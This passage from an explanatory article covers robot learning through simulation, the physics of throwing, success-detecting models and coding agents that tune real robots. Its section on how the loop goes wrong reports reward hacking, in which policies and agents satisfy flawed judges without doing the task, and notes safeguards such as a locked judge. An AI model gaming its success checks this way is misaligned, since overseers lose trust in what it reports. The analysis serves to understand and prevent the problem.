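By 2026, companies were offering similar tools. According to The Robot Report, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT says its Genie Sim 3.0 can create a scene from text or an image in minutes, while older methods took hours. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes rebuilding one real task in simulation and creating thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, object positions and physical properties. The variations partly make up for poor estimates. A robot that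 has practised with friction values from 0.3 to 0.6 has a reasonable chance of coping with the real value, even if nobody knows it exactly. World Labs says robots trained this way learned complex tasks without real-world training data and worked reliably for hours.

AI agents can also invent the scenes. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* describes SceneSmith, a system whose agents generate virtual rooms. Researchers tested robot policies in 100 of these rooms and had a vision-language model judge each attempt. People agreed with its judgements more than 99% of the time, which shows that the model could recognise a failed chore. The researchers tested separately whether the simulated objects behave like real ones, for example by putting a policy trained largely on real-world data into the rooms.

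Earlier systems had therefore already turned images into simulations automatically. Argon's main advantage is flexibility. A fixed chain of programs can handle only the kinds of objects its designers planned for, which may not include a bin with a foot pedal. Argon writes the simulation as code, so it can add a pedal, connect it to a lid and write the practice program. It could also render the simulated scene from the original camera position, compare it with the photo and correct any edges that don't line up.

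That flexibility also means a language model may fill in a plausible number when it lacks a measurement, and a wrong hinge position can look reasonable in the finished file. Specialised software is often better at measuring shapes from images, so the best arrangement may be for Argon to call such software for measurements and write the rest itself. Google hasn't said whether Argon did this for the cornhole board or the desk.

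Faster scene-building would matter most if robots came to do much of their learning in simulation, as Vedder predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He expects robot models to develop as language models did, first imitating large collections of examples and then improving by trial and error. For the second stage, he favours conventional physics simulators with scenes taken from the real world. Doing this at scale would require more scenes than a company's engineers could build by hand, and an automatic way to find the bad ones, such as running the same policy in a sample of the simulated scenes and their real counterparts and comparing the success rates.

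## How does practice in simulation carry over to a real throw?

A robot that fumbles a mug can look again and adjust its grip, but it can't correct a bag it has already thrown, which at regulation distance flies for about 1.3 seconds. *Catch, Throw, Repeat* (2026), a paper about robots that juggle with people, notes that most earlier work on robotic throwing doesn't use vision even during the release motion. Any difference between the simulated throw and the real one therefore affects where the bag lands, with no chance to correct it.

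### Speed, angle and release

If a bag lands at the height it left the hand, and air resistance is negligible, it travels a horizontal distance of

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the release speed, θ is the launch angle above the horizontal, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

Apollo's actual throwing distance is unknown, so this example uses the regulation 8.2 metres to the board's front edge. The hole is about a metre farther, which changes the results only slightly. At 45 degrees, sin(2θ) is 1, so the bag has to leave the hand at √(9.81 × 8.2), or about 9 metres per second. Because the formula squares the speed, a bag thrown 1% too fast goes 2% too far, or 16 centimetres, which is slightly more than the width of the hole.

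In reality the hand is higher than the hole. If it is higher by h, the formula becomes

R = (v cos θ / g) × (v sin θ + √(v² sin² θ + 2gh))

With h at 75 centimetres, the same throw goes about 8.9 metres, so the robot can slow the throw to 8.6 metres per second. This barely helps with precision, since a 1% speed error still moves the landing point by 15 centimetres.

The launch angle depends on when the hand lets go. Suppose a straight arm swings underhand from the shoulder. The hand moves at right angles to the arm, so the bag leaves horizontally if the arm is pointing straight down, and at 45 degrees if the arm has swung 45 degrees past that point. If the arm is 70 centimetres long, each centimetre the hand travels adds about 0.8 degrees to the launch angle. At this speed the hand travels 4 centimetres in less than 5 milliseconds, and letting go 4 centimetres late adds 3.3 degrees.

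| Intended launch angle | Speed needed for 8.2 m | Effect of 1% too much speed | Effect of letting go 4 cm late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 9.3 m/s | 16 cm long | 35 cm long |
| 45° | 9.0 m/s | 16 cm long | Almost none |
| 55° | 9.3 m/s | 16 cm long | 35 cm short |

At 45 degrees, the steeper launch shortens the throw by about 5 centimetres, but the bag also starts slightly farther forward and higher up, which makes up the difference. At the other angles, a shift of a few centimetres in the release point can easily change whether the bag hits or misses.

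Argon corrected Apollo's real throws by moving the release point a few centimetres. In this simple model, that would have had little effect on a 45-degree throw. So Apollo probably threw at a clearly flatter or steeper angle, or its hand was still speeding up or slowing down at release, in which case letting go later also changed the speed.

### Where the real throw differs

Some errors are the same on every throw and others vary. One change of aim can correct the throws if every bag lands 30 centimetres short, but not if one lands 30 centimetres short and the next 30 centimetres long. Air resistance mostly causes the same error every time. By a rough estimate, it shortens the flight of a bag that stays flat by 30 centimetres, and more if the bag tumbles, but the loss is about the same on each throw if the robot throws consistently.

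The bag's position in the hand is a bigger problem. A soft bag sags over the fingers and its filling shifts, so its centre of mass can change with each grip. If the centre is 3 centimetres farther from the shoulder than in the simulation, the bag moves about 4% faster and lands about 70 centimetres too far. *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with a screwdriver, which swings forward and leaves much faster if the robot holds it near the tip. If a person puts the bag in the robot's hand the same way every time, much of this variation disappears.

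The time the fingers take to let go also varies. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that throws, catches and bats baseballs. Ordinary touch sensors were too slow to time its releases, so the researchers filmed them at 1,000 frames per second. The ball left the hand 39 to 67 milliseconds after the command to open, depending on the ball's mass and the arm's position and motion. A hand moving at 9 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in the 28 milliseconds between those extremes. A simulation with a fixed delay that is right for one throw could therefore be badly wrong for a faster one.

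A robot hand also lets go gradually. In *Throwing a Tight Spiral American Football by a Humanoid Robot*, Mahboob and Weng (2026) used a Unitree G1, a small humanoid with three-fingered hands. After the thumb opened, the other fingers stayed in contact with the ball for 78.5 milliseconds on average and kept changing its motion. When the researchers left this phase uncontrolled, the average angle between the ball's nose and its direction of flight grew from 19 to 35 degrees before the ball was free. Fingers that drag on one side of a cornhole bag can also change its speed and direction, though the bag has no nose to keep straight.

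Several of the throwing systems in *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hold the object in a cup instead of fingers. This simplifies the release, but the robot can no longer pick things up in the usual way.

Motors also cause errors, because a fast throw takes them close to their limits. In the last 50 milliseconds of one football throw, the motor that bends the G1's waist was at its limit 91% of the time. Mahboob and Weng also blame overheating and gradual wear for the difference between their planned and actual throws. These errors can change during a session, so a correction that works on the fifth throw may be slightly wrong by the thirtieth.

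Finally, a swinging arm pushes the rest of the robot the other way. If Apollo's torso is rocking backwards at 10 centimetres per second when the bag leaves, the bag lands about 13 centimetres short. Mahboob and Weng estimated the motion of the robot's pelvis and adjusted the commands to the arm to compensate.

### Measuring the robot and varying the simulation

Roboticists have two standard ways of dealing with the reality gap. They can make the simulation more like the robot, which is called system identification, or make the policy less dependent on the simulation's details, which is called domain randomisation.

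In system identification, an engineer sends the real robot a series of motor commands and records how its joints move. The simulated robot then gets the same commands. A program searches for the physical quantities p, such as friction and motor delay, that make

J(p) = Σₜ ‖q_real(t) − q_sim(t; p)‖²

as small as possible. Here q_real(t) is the recorded position of the joints at time t, and q_sim(t; p) is their simulated position. This is a least-squares objective, because it adds up the squares of the differences.

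Suppose a real elbow passes through 10, 22 and 35 degrees at three moments. With no motor delay, the simulated elbow is at 14, 27 and 40 degrees, and the squared differences add up to 16 + 25 + 25 = 66. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, it is at 11, 22 and 34 degrees, and the sum is 2. With 20 milliseconds, it is at 7, 17 and 29 degrees, and the sum is 70. The program therefore selects a delay of about 10 milliseconds. A real problem has many joints, thousands of measurements and several unknowns, but the method is the same.

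The method can only adjust quantities that the simulator contains. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit with a commercial robot arm whose gears have complicated friction and lag. They fitted the arm's friction, damping and motor inertia by least squares, then trained a throwing policy in the improved simulator. The policy threw well in simulation but noticeably worse on the real arm.

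The researchers got better results by adding a small neural network to the simulator. At every step, the network took in each motor's errors over the last tenth of a second and output a correcting torque. They trained it until the simulated arm moved like the recorded one. The policy trained in this simulator threw farther on the real arm than any other, and its real throws came closest to its simulated ones. A policy from the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball at all.

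Domain randomisation is the technique behind the varied practice scenes that World Labs generates. In each practice throw the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay from chosen ranges, and training looks for the policy π that does best on average:

max over π of E[score(π, p)], with p drawn at random from the ranges

Randomising the simulation works well for walking, because the robot can sense its foot slipping and react. During a throw, a policy that reads the joint sensors may detect that the arm is swinging too slowly and push harder before the release, but it can't react to anything that happens afterwards. Randomisation can only help with those later events by favouring throws that don't depend on them much.

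If the simulator varies the moment of release, the robot should learn to favour launch angles near 45 degrees, where timing matters least. If it varies the friction of the board, the robot should learn to favour throws that drop the bag straight into the hole, although those need a more accurate speed. Varying either too widely can force the robot to prepare for conditions it will never meet, which makes it less precise in real throws.

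Fey and colleagues also tried randomisation without the correcting network, but the throws were unstable. When they put the arm on a four-legged robot and trained the two together, they still randomised the legs and body. That robot threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation. It held the ball in a small bucket because grasping and releasing it was too difficult for the gripper.

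There is no published information on whether Argon used either remedy for cornhole. The real throws partly served the same purpose, because a correction can cancel a constant error even if no one knows whether it came from the fingers, the motors or the air.

### Searching for a few numbers or training a whole policy

The simplest way to train a throw is to search for the best settings for a throwing routine. With 20 values each for speed, launch angle and release point, there are 8,000 combinations to simulate. At two seconds of simulated time per throw, that is 8 million steps, which an ordinary computer can probably run in minutes. Many combinations will land the bag in the hole, so the program can choose one for which nearby combinations also succeed. Small errors are then less likely to matter.

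The difficult part is choosing parameters that have a useful effect. *Robotic Boomerang Throwing via Model-Based Release Design* (2026) uses a fast simulation of the last moments of contact to test which of several candidate parameters control the boomerang's spin. This is easier than optimising every part of the movement at once.

This kind of routine is also easy to correct on the real robot. When a ball thrown by AthenaZero missed its target, a program adjusted the release velocity or timing based on the size and direction of the miss. This took about three seconds of computing, compared with about five minutes to calculate each original throwing movement.

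The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network controls all the joints and learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-Body Dynamic Throwing with Legged Manipulators*, trained a humanoid called Chuck to throw a ball in this way, with about 4,000 simulated copies practising at once. Their main reward was

1 − min(E / r, 1)

where E is the closest the ball came to the target and r is the distance to the target. At 8.2 metres, a miss of 41 centimetres scores 0.95 and a miss of 8 centimetres scores 0.99. The formula gives partial credit to bad throws, which helps at the start, but it hardly distinguishes between a near miss and a hit. A policy for cornhole would probably need an additional reward for getting the bag in.

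Reinforcement learning has trouble connecting a late reward to the movements that earned it. Munn and colleagues therefore gave the reward as soon as the simulated ball was 25 centimetres from the hand, using the equations of projectile motion to calculate the rest of its path. They gave the robot a second reward for staying upright without hitting itself or the ground. They also added a 100-millisecond delay between the command to release the ball and the moment it left the simulated hand, to match Chuck's slow fingers.

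This approach can find movements that nobody would think to write down. In simulation, whole-body policies threw farther and more accurately than arm-only policies and were more stable. The drawback is that a trained network has no setting for the release point, so an engineer has to build one in or train the network further after a miss. Munn and colleagues report some success with the real Chuck, along with limitations.

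Fey and colleagues shortened the search by giving their policy a rough throwing movement as a hint and letting it depart from that movement wherever doing so improved the throw. They designed the movement by hand but note that it could also come from a human demonstration. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) rewards a simulated robot for reproducing the object's path from a demonstration, as X-SIM does, and also starts the robot's hand in a pose based on the person's.

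Argon could have used either method. 何's description sounds more like a routine with adjustable numbers, because Argon could change the release point directly between throws. Learning from "a few real shots" also fits a routine, since three or four throws are enough to adjust one or two numbers but give a large neural network very little to learn from. Argon could also have combined the two methods, using one controller to keep the robot balanced, which Google DeepMind may already have had, and a simpler routine for the arm.

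### TossingBot, Eureka and DrEureka

TossingBot combined physics and practice in a similar way seven years before Argon. Its industrial arm picked objects out of a bin and threw them into boxes beyond its reach. It always launched at 45 degrees from a fixed height and distance, so it only had to choose the speed. A formula gave a first estimate, v̂, and a neural network used camera images of the objects to add a correction, δ, so the final speed was v = v̂ + δ.

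Every throw, including the misses, provided an example for the network. Suppose the arm throws a block at 4.0 metres per second, and the block lands where the formula predicts it would at 3.7. That throw is an example in which the right correction for that block and grip was 0.3 metres per second.

After 15,000 attempts, TossingBot got 84.7% of its throws of familiar objects into the right box. With new objects it reached 82.3%, slightly better than the 80.1% average of 15 volunteers who stood in the robot's place. A version that used only the formula got 61.3% of its real throws of familiar objects into the right box, compared with 82.6% in simulation. The simulated objects were different and fewer, so the comparison is rough, but much of the drop probably came from air resistance and contact with the gripper, which the formula leaves out.

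People wrote TossingBot's formula and training program. Eureka, a 2023 system, used a language model for part of that work. The model read a description of the task and the simulator's code, then wrote several reward functions, code that scores a robot's attempts. A separate program trained a policy with each one, and the language model then used the results to write better versions. Eureka worked only in simulation, and people still had to do a lot of adjustment to move its policies to real robots.

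In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to real robots. They first told the language model to include safety in the reward, for example by penalising jerky movements or excessive force. A program then tested the resulting policy in simulation, changing one physical quantity at a time, and recorded the lowest and highest values at which the policy still worked. The language model used these limits to decide which quantities to randomise and how widely, and the system trained the final policies with that randomisation.

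With this method, a four-legged robot walked 34% faster than it did with settings designed by people, and a robot hand turned a cube nearly four times as much in the same time. The four-legged robot also learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes at a time.

DrEureka relied on people for two jobs that Argon apparently did for itself in the cornhole test. Researchers had to supply a working simulation of the robot and the task, and they had to try the finished policies on the real robot to find the best one. The simulated scores weren't comparable because each policy had trained under different conditions. But DrEureka's policies worked on the real robot without further adjustment, while Argon's throw needed some. This is partly because a robot on a yoga ball can correct its balance many times a second, whereas a robot can't correct a throw after releasing the bag.

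### Throws since 2025

*Catch, Throw, Repeat* says that precise throwing policies have always been trained at least partly on the real robot. Apollo's session fits that pattern. The policy in *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei, 2026) may be an exception, depending on what counts as precise. It started from demonstrations in which a person moved the robot arm by hand, then practised in simulation. On the real arm, it got up to 90% of its throws into a basket without hitting the obstacles in between, using objects it hadn't practised with.

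| Work | Robot | Target | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2019 | Industrial arm | Box with a 25 × 15 cm opening, just out of reach | 84.7% with familiar objects |
| Fey and colleagues, 2025 | Four-legged robot with an arm and a bucket | None; distance only | About 20 m |
| Kasaei and colleagues, 2026 | Robot arm | Basket behind obstacles | Up to 90% |
| Mahboob and Weng, 2026 | Unitree G1 humanoid | None; quality of the spiral | Up to 5.35 m/s |
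| Morgan and colleagues, 2026 | AthenaZero, two arms on a fixed base | 25 cm square at 7.3 m | On target at 21.4 m/s; no success rate |
| Argon with Apollo, 2026 | Humanoid | 15 cm hole, distance unpublished | Seven in a row after corrections |

Apollo's hole was the smallest of these targets, although a bag that lands on the board can still slide in. The comparison also depends heavily on distance. At the G1's best speed of 5.35 metres per second, a bag thrown at 45 degrees over level ground would travel only 2.9 metres, about a third of the distance between regulation boards. If Apollo threw from the full 8.2 metres, it needed a much faster and more precisely timed swing than if the researchers had moved the board closer.

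The amount of equipment also differs. Morgan and colleagues used a high-speed camera to work out the release timing and a motion-capture system to track the ball. Mahboob and Weng tracked the football and the robot's hand with six motion-capture cameras. 何 mentions only the cameras in Apollo's eyes. If Argon had no other measurements, it couldn't have observed the release in nearly as much detail and would have had to rely mainly on where each bag landed.

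## How does the model learn from watching the robot's own attempts?

In the last stage of the cornhole test, Argon looked at the result of each real throw and then moved the release point, according to 何. Engineers normally do this themselves by recording an attempt, judging the outcome, inferring the cause, changing a number or a line of code, and trying again. 何 doesn't say whether Argon got the landing spot from video, a still picture or a researcher's note.

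### Correcting a short throw

Suppose Apollo throws two bags in a row at 35 degrees from regulation distance, and both land 12 centimetres short (these numbers are invented). Two misses in the same place suggest a constant error.

In the simple arm model used earlier, letting go one centimetre later at this angle adds about 10 centimetres to the throw. Argon moves the release point 1.2 centimetres later, a delay of just over a millisecond at that speed. The third bag lands 3 centimetres short. The change added 9 centimetres instead of the predicted 12, or 7.5 for each centimetre of release, so moving the release another 0.4 centimetres later should be about right.

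Releasing the bag later can correct the throw even if an early release didn't cause the miss. An arm that swings 0.7% too slowly would also have dropped both bags 12 centimetres short, and a later release would have made up the distance. But the bags would fall short again if Apollo switched to a 45-degree throw, where the release point hardly affects distance. Video can help distinguish the two causes, because an early release lowers the top of the bag's arc by about 8 centimetres, while a slow swing lowers it by only about 2. The robot's joint sensors would probably identify the cause faster.

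Plain trial and error doesn't identify why a throw missed. If the program's only feedback is whether each bag went in, two misses don't show what to change. It has to try letting go earlier and later, swinging faster and slower, and aiming higher and lower. At five throws for each change, that is 30 throws, which takes almost no effort in simulation but is tedious with real bags.

Numerical feedback control uses the size of the miss but follows a fixed rule, such as "for every 10 centimetres short, let go one centimetre later". The program that corrected AthenaZero's baseball throws worked roughly like this. Such a rule is fast and needs no large model, but someone has to choose the right quantity to adjust and a reasonable size for the adjustment. If letting go one centimetre later really moved the bag 20 centimetres, a throw that landed 12 centimetres short would be followed by one 12 centimetres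 long, and the misses would keep alternating.

A model that can interpret the video might also detect that the bag is catching on a finger, which a fixed rule can't do, and it could rewrite the routine so that the hand opens wider. For ordinary misses, a fixed rule is probably better, and a model like Argon can write one.

### Success, timing, progress and value

The loop depends first on success detection, which means judging whether the robot did the task. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) describe it as the basis for deciding whether to try again or move to the next step of a plan. Their model is part of a Google DeepMind series that interprets scenes and plans for robots ("ER" stands for "embodied reasoning"). They note that objects can block the view, the light can be poor and the instruction can be ambiguous. Many robots also have one camera overhead and another on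 the wrist, so the model has to combine views that may each show only part of the result.

To find a cause, the model also needs to identify when something happened. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, calls this "moment finding". Its sample prompt asks for the time in seconds when the task was completed, or an empty answer if it never was. The guide also describes progress classification, which sorts a video into one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%.

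A value function is a running estimate of how good the robot's situation is. In its simplest form,

V(o) = the probability that the robot will succeed, given the observation o

assuming that it carries on with its present policy. Suppose a robot has to put a can in a bin. V might be 0.6 at the start, 0.8 once the robot has a firm grip and 0.3 when the can begins to slip. The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 shows which moment to blame, so training can discourage the movements just before it. A "dense" value function gives a number throughout the attempt, where a success detector gives one verdict at the end.

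Value and progress can differ. A cornhole throw is nearly complete once the bag is in the air, but its value may already be zero.

### How well models judge a video

Graesser and Xu report that ER 1.6, released in April 2026, beat both ER 1.5 and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash at success detection. They tested single-camera and multi-camera judgement on different examples, so the scores can't show how much a second camera helps.

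The next version evaluates raw video instead of still pictures, so it can detect a spill or slip mid-attempt. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports 57.4% accuracy for progress classification, ahead of earlier and competing models and compared with 20% for random guessing. That accuracy is useful for noticing that a robot is stuck, but it makes for a rough training signal because the model chooses the wrong progress band about 43% of the time.

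For moment finding, ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee pours at 30 millilitres a second, that error puts about 29 millilitres too much or too little in the cup. The error is too large to time a throw, because the bag's whole flight lasts little longer than that. A model correcting throws has to work from the landing spot or use ordinary tracking software to find the release.

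Rao lists progress estimation and dense value functions among Argon's uses. The nearest independent evidence is for an older Google model, Gemini 3 Flash. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell if a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.77. This measure averages a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

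Models did well when an object's motion showed the result, which makes cornhole one of the easier games to judge. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, such as pushing a peg fully into a hole. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", even with more reasoning. Cropping the video to the relevant part improved the best model's score by a little over two percentage points.

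A judge that scores 0.77 can let many failures into the training examples early on, when most attempts fail. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures. It accepts about 15 successes and 18 failures, so more than half of the examples it accepts as good are failures. Once the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the same judge accepts about 62 successes and only 5 failures.

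*VLAW* (2026) describes a simple way to make a judge stricter. Its vision-language model passed too many failed attempts when it answered yes or no directly, so the researchers accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of failures accepted. A strict threshold can also reject real successes, but discarding a good example usually does less harm than learning from a bad one.

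A reward model, which scores the robot's attempts, can help even when it is imperfect. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* started with a policy and a reward model that were both trained only on a tabletop task with blocks, never on bananas. After eight hours of practice using the reward model's scores, the success rate at moving a banana around the table rose from about 63% to about 85%.

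### Hindsight labelling

A failed attempt at one task is often a good example of another. If a robot is supposed to put a can in the bin but sets it down beside the bin, the recording is still a good example of "put the can beside the bin". Hindsight labelling means describing what the robot actually did and using that description as the training label. In the same way, a bag that lands 12 centimetres short shows how to hit a spot 12 centimetres closer. TossingBot learned from its misses this way.

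The method also helps with successful recordings, because "clear the table" is a vague label for five minutes of work. A model can split the recording into steps, note that the left hand lost its grip on a cup, and mark the second grasp as the better one. People can do this too, but they have to watch the whole recording.

Rao calls Argon's version "agentic multimodal hindsight labeling" and says it includes detailed understanding of dexterity. "Agentic" presumably means that Argon can work through a recording in several steps, for example by returning to a few frames and enlarging them. "Multimodal" suggests that it can use records besides the video. Joint or force readings would be especially useful for understanding contact, which cameras capture least well.

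### ENPIRE: coding agents with real robots

Rao also lists self-improvement on hardware as a use for Argon. The most detailed example of this approach is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers gave real robots to coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs on their own. The fleet had eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent.

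In the first stage, an agent and its human supervisors set limits on the arms' movements for each task and built two programs, one to judge success and one to reset the scene. To help build the judging program, people recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specified how accurate and fast the program had to be.

The agents' solutions were sensible. The judge for pushing a pin into a hole combined the camera view with the height of the hand and an estimate of the force. The judge for the zip-tie used two cameras to check that the strap passed through the head, and returned a result in under 150 milliseconds. To reset the graphics-card task, the robot pulled the card out of the motherboard and carried it to a parking position.

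In the second stage the agents worked alone. They could read research papers, rewrite the training code, run trials and copy each other's ideas, but they couldn't change the judge or the reset program. Their instructions set a target of 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts.

NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows one run on the pin task in which the agents tried 86 ideas in a little over three hours. Most made no difference. One of the most useful, which added 10.8 percentage points, was to penalise the policy for straying too far from the demonstrations. The page's overview also lists a gain of 12.5 points from a step called "Re-evaluate". If that means testing the same policy again, a large part of the apparent progress was chance variation between tests.

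NVIDIA says the finished policies reached 99% on five tasks, including seating a graphics card and tying a zip-tie. But this figure is "pass@8", which counts a task as successful if the robot manages it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each try would reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries aren't independent, because the robot sees each failure before trying again, and they want to measure recovery as well as precision. Pass@8 is reasonable for a pin that the robot can pick up again, but it would be a poor measure for a part that breaks on the first bad push.

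The 50-attempt target is stricter in one way, since a policy has to keep succeeding, but a policy can still reach it partly by luck, as with Apollo's streak. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would reach it after about 240 attempts on average.

Real hardware was much harder than simulation. In a task called Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline. All three coding agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied between trials.

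Using more robots made the work faster but less efficient. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Push-T therefore took about 16 robot-hours instead of 5. The robots stood idle while agents read logs and wrote code, and the number of tokens needed for a successful policy grew much faster than the time fell.

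Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed to see images. On an easier version of Push-T, an agent that could view images directly finished first. An agent with no images came second, ahead of one that relied on a separate model to describe them. Numerical records of an attempt can evidently replace much of the information an agent would get from images, and slow or vague descriptions can leave it worse off than having no descriptions.

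Practice on real robots suits ENPIRE's tasks better than it would suit cornhole. The grippers have a force limit, so a bad attempt to insert a pin usually ends in a harmless stall, whereas a humanoid that swings its arm badly could fall over.

### How the loop goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that the judge scores an attempt wrongly. *RoboReward (2026)* gives two examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey instead of placing it on the towel below, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot successfully opened a drawer. The first kind of error teaches the robot to stop early, and the second reduces the reward for completing the task.

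Some errors are harder to notice because the robot still improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which could be due to chance.

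The explanation is in how this kind of training changes the robot's habits. In the ideal case, it changes the probability p of each outcome x to

p_new(x) = p_old(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r is the score, β controls how cautiously the policy changes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer 20% of the time, opens the wrong one 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The judge gives 0.8 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for the rest. With β at 0.5, the right drawer rises to 39% and the wrong one to 29%. Both grow at the expense of attempts that achieve nothing.

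The usual test of a judge, which compares its scores for a random success and a random failure, can miss this. Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row:

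| Source of the scores | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected pictures | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The gap between 24.2% and 10.0% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, but it matches the simulated result. To make the corrected pictures, the researchers redrew each simulated attempt with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing and earned a low score.

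Argon can explain a miss wrongly even when the judge identifies every miss correctly. For example, if a warming motor is slowing the arm but Argon attributes the miss to the release point, the next bag may still go in, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. A few throws later, the bags fall short again. A good check is to use the explanation to predict something else before the throw, such as the height of the arc, or to restore the old setting and see whether the old miss comes back. Length and detail are not evidence that an explanation is right, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tended to reason for longer when their verdicts were wrong.

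Finally, an agent may find a way to pass the success test without doing the task. If a cornhole program counts a bag as "in" when it disappears from the camera's view of the board, a bag thrown over the back also counts. This can happen without any intent to cheat, as it did with the simulated robot that jammed itself into the microwave. ENPIRE guarded against this by locking the judge before policy training began. While an agent was designing the zip-tie judge, the researchers also kept it from training on the test examples or changing the scoring method.

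A test can be flawed even if the agent can't change it, so it helps to have a separate check that the agent never trains on. In cornhole, a person can count the bags in the hole. For a graphics card, someone could switch on the computer to see whether the card works.

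## How does Argon control robots without training on the task?

Argon learned cornhole from a video and practised in a simulation, but it can do simpler jobs with just camera images, a list of commands and written instructions. Three control demonstrations are easier to examine than the cornhole test because Rao published their prompts. One used a real robot arm, one used the four-legged robot Spot, and one took place entirely in generated video.

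### The mug and the napkin

A mug lies on its side on a table, and the arm has to stand it up and put a crumpled napkin inside. Argon gets pictures from a camera on the arm's wrist, along with a small text file called `obs.json`. The file gives the hand's position, whether the hand is holding anything, the workspace limits and the result of the last command.

Software on the robot's computer adds markings to each picture before Argon receives it. Yellow numbers show positions on the table in centimetres, on a grid with lines 2 cm apart. A cyan cross shows where the robot's fingers would meet, cyan brackets show how far apart they are, and a green line shows which way the object points. Vision-language models often misjudge distances in unmarked photos, but with the grid, Argon only has to read the nearest numbers.

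It answers with the arm's motion primitives:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `look_at` | Points the wrist camera at a spot |
| `deproject` | Converts a point in the picture into a position on a surface |
| `grasp` | Moves to a position at a given angle and closes the fingers |
| `place` | Sets the object down at a given position and height |
| `goto`, `move_by` | Moves the hand to a position, or by a small amount |
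| `place_until_contact`, `move_until_contact` | Moves until the hand or the object meets resistance |

Here is how one turn might go, with invented numbers. The software takes a picture, adds the markings and updates the file. Argon finds the middle of the mug 47% of the way across the picture and 61% of the way down, with the green line at 40 degrees. It writes one sentence about what it sees, then this:

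```python
# Thought: The mug is on its side. Grasp it across the middle.
x, y = robot.deproject(u=0.47, v=0.61, z_plane=0.04)
robot.grasp(x=x, y=y, z=0.04, yaw_deg=40, pitch_deg=90)
```

The second line is needed because a point in a picture corresponds to a whole line of sight. If the camera is at C and the line of sight has direction d, every point on the line has the form C + t·d. The software finds the point at the requested height, which here is 4 cm, half the thickness of the mug. If the camera is 20 cm above the table and the line of sight is 30 degrees from vertical, the mug's middle is 9.2 cm to the side of the camera. If Argon had entered a height of zero, the software would have calculated 11.5 cm, and a finger might have come down on the mug instead of beside it.

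The software then calculates the joint angles, lowers the open hand from straight above (`pitch_deg=90`) and closes the fingers. It reports the result and takes a new picture, which begins the next turn. To stand the mug up, Argon can tip the hand toward horizontal so the mug turns with it, then lower the mug until it touches the table.

Argon has to choose at the start how closely to supervise the arm. The coarsest option in Rao's prompt takes 2 to 4 model calls: look, grasp, place, done. A middle option of 4 to 7 calls adds a pause above the object to check that the fingers are on either side of it. The finest option takes 8 to 20 calls and moves the hand in small steps, with a new picture after each. If each answer takes five seconds, three calls add 15 seconds and 20 calls add 100. Fine control is worth the wait when grasping a mug handle, but probably not when grasping a napkin.

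If the fingers close on nothing, the software returns the status `grasp_failed`. The prompt includes an instruction to look at the object again and retry. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of recovery with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled robots in 12 benchmarks by writing numerical commands. Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failure.

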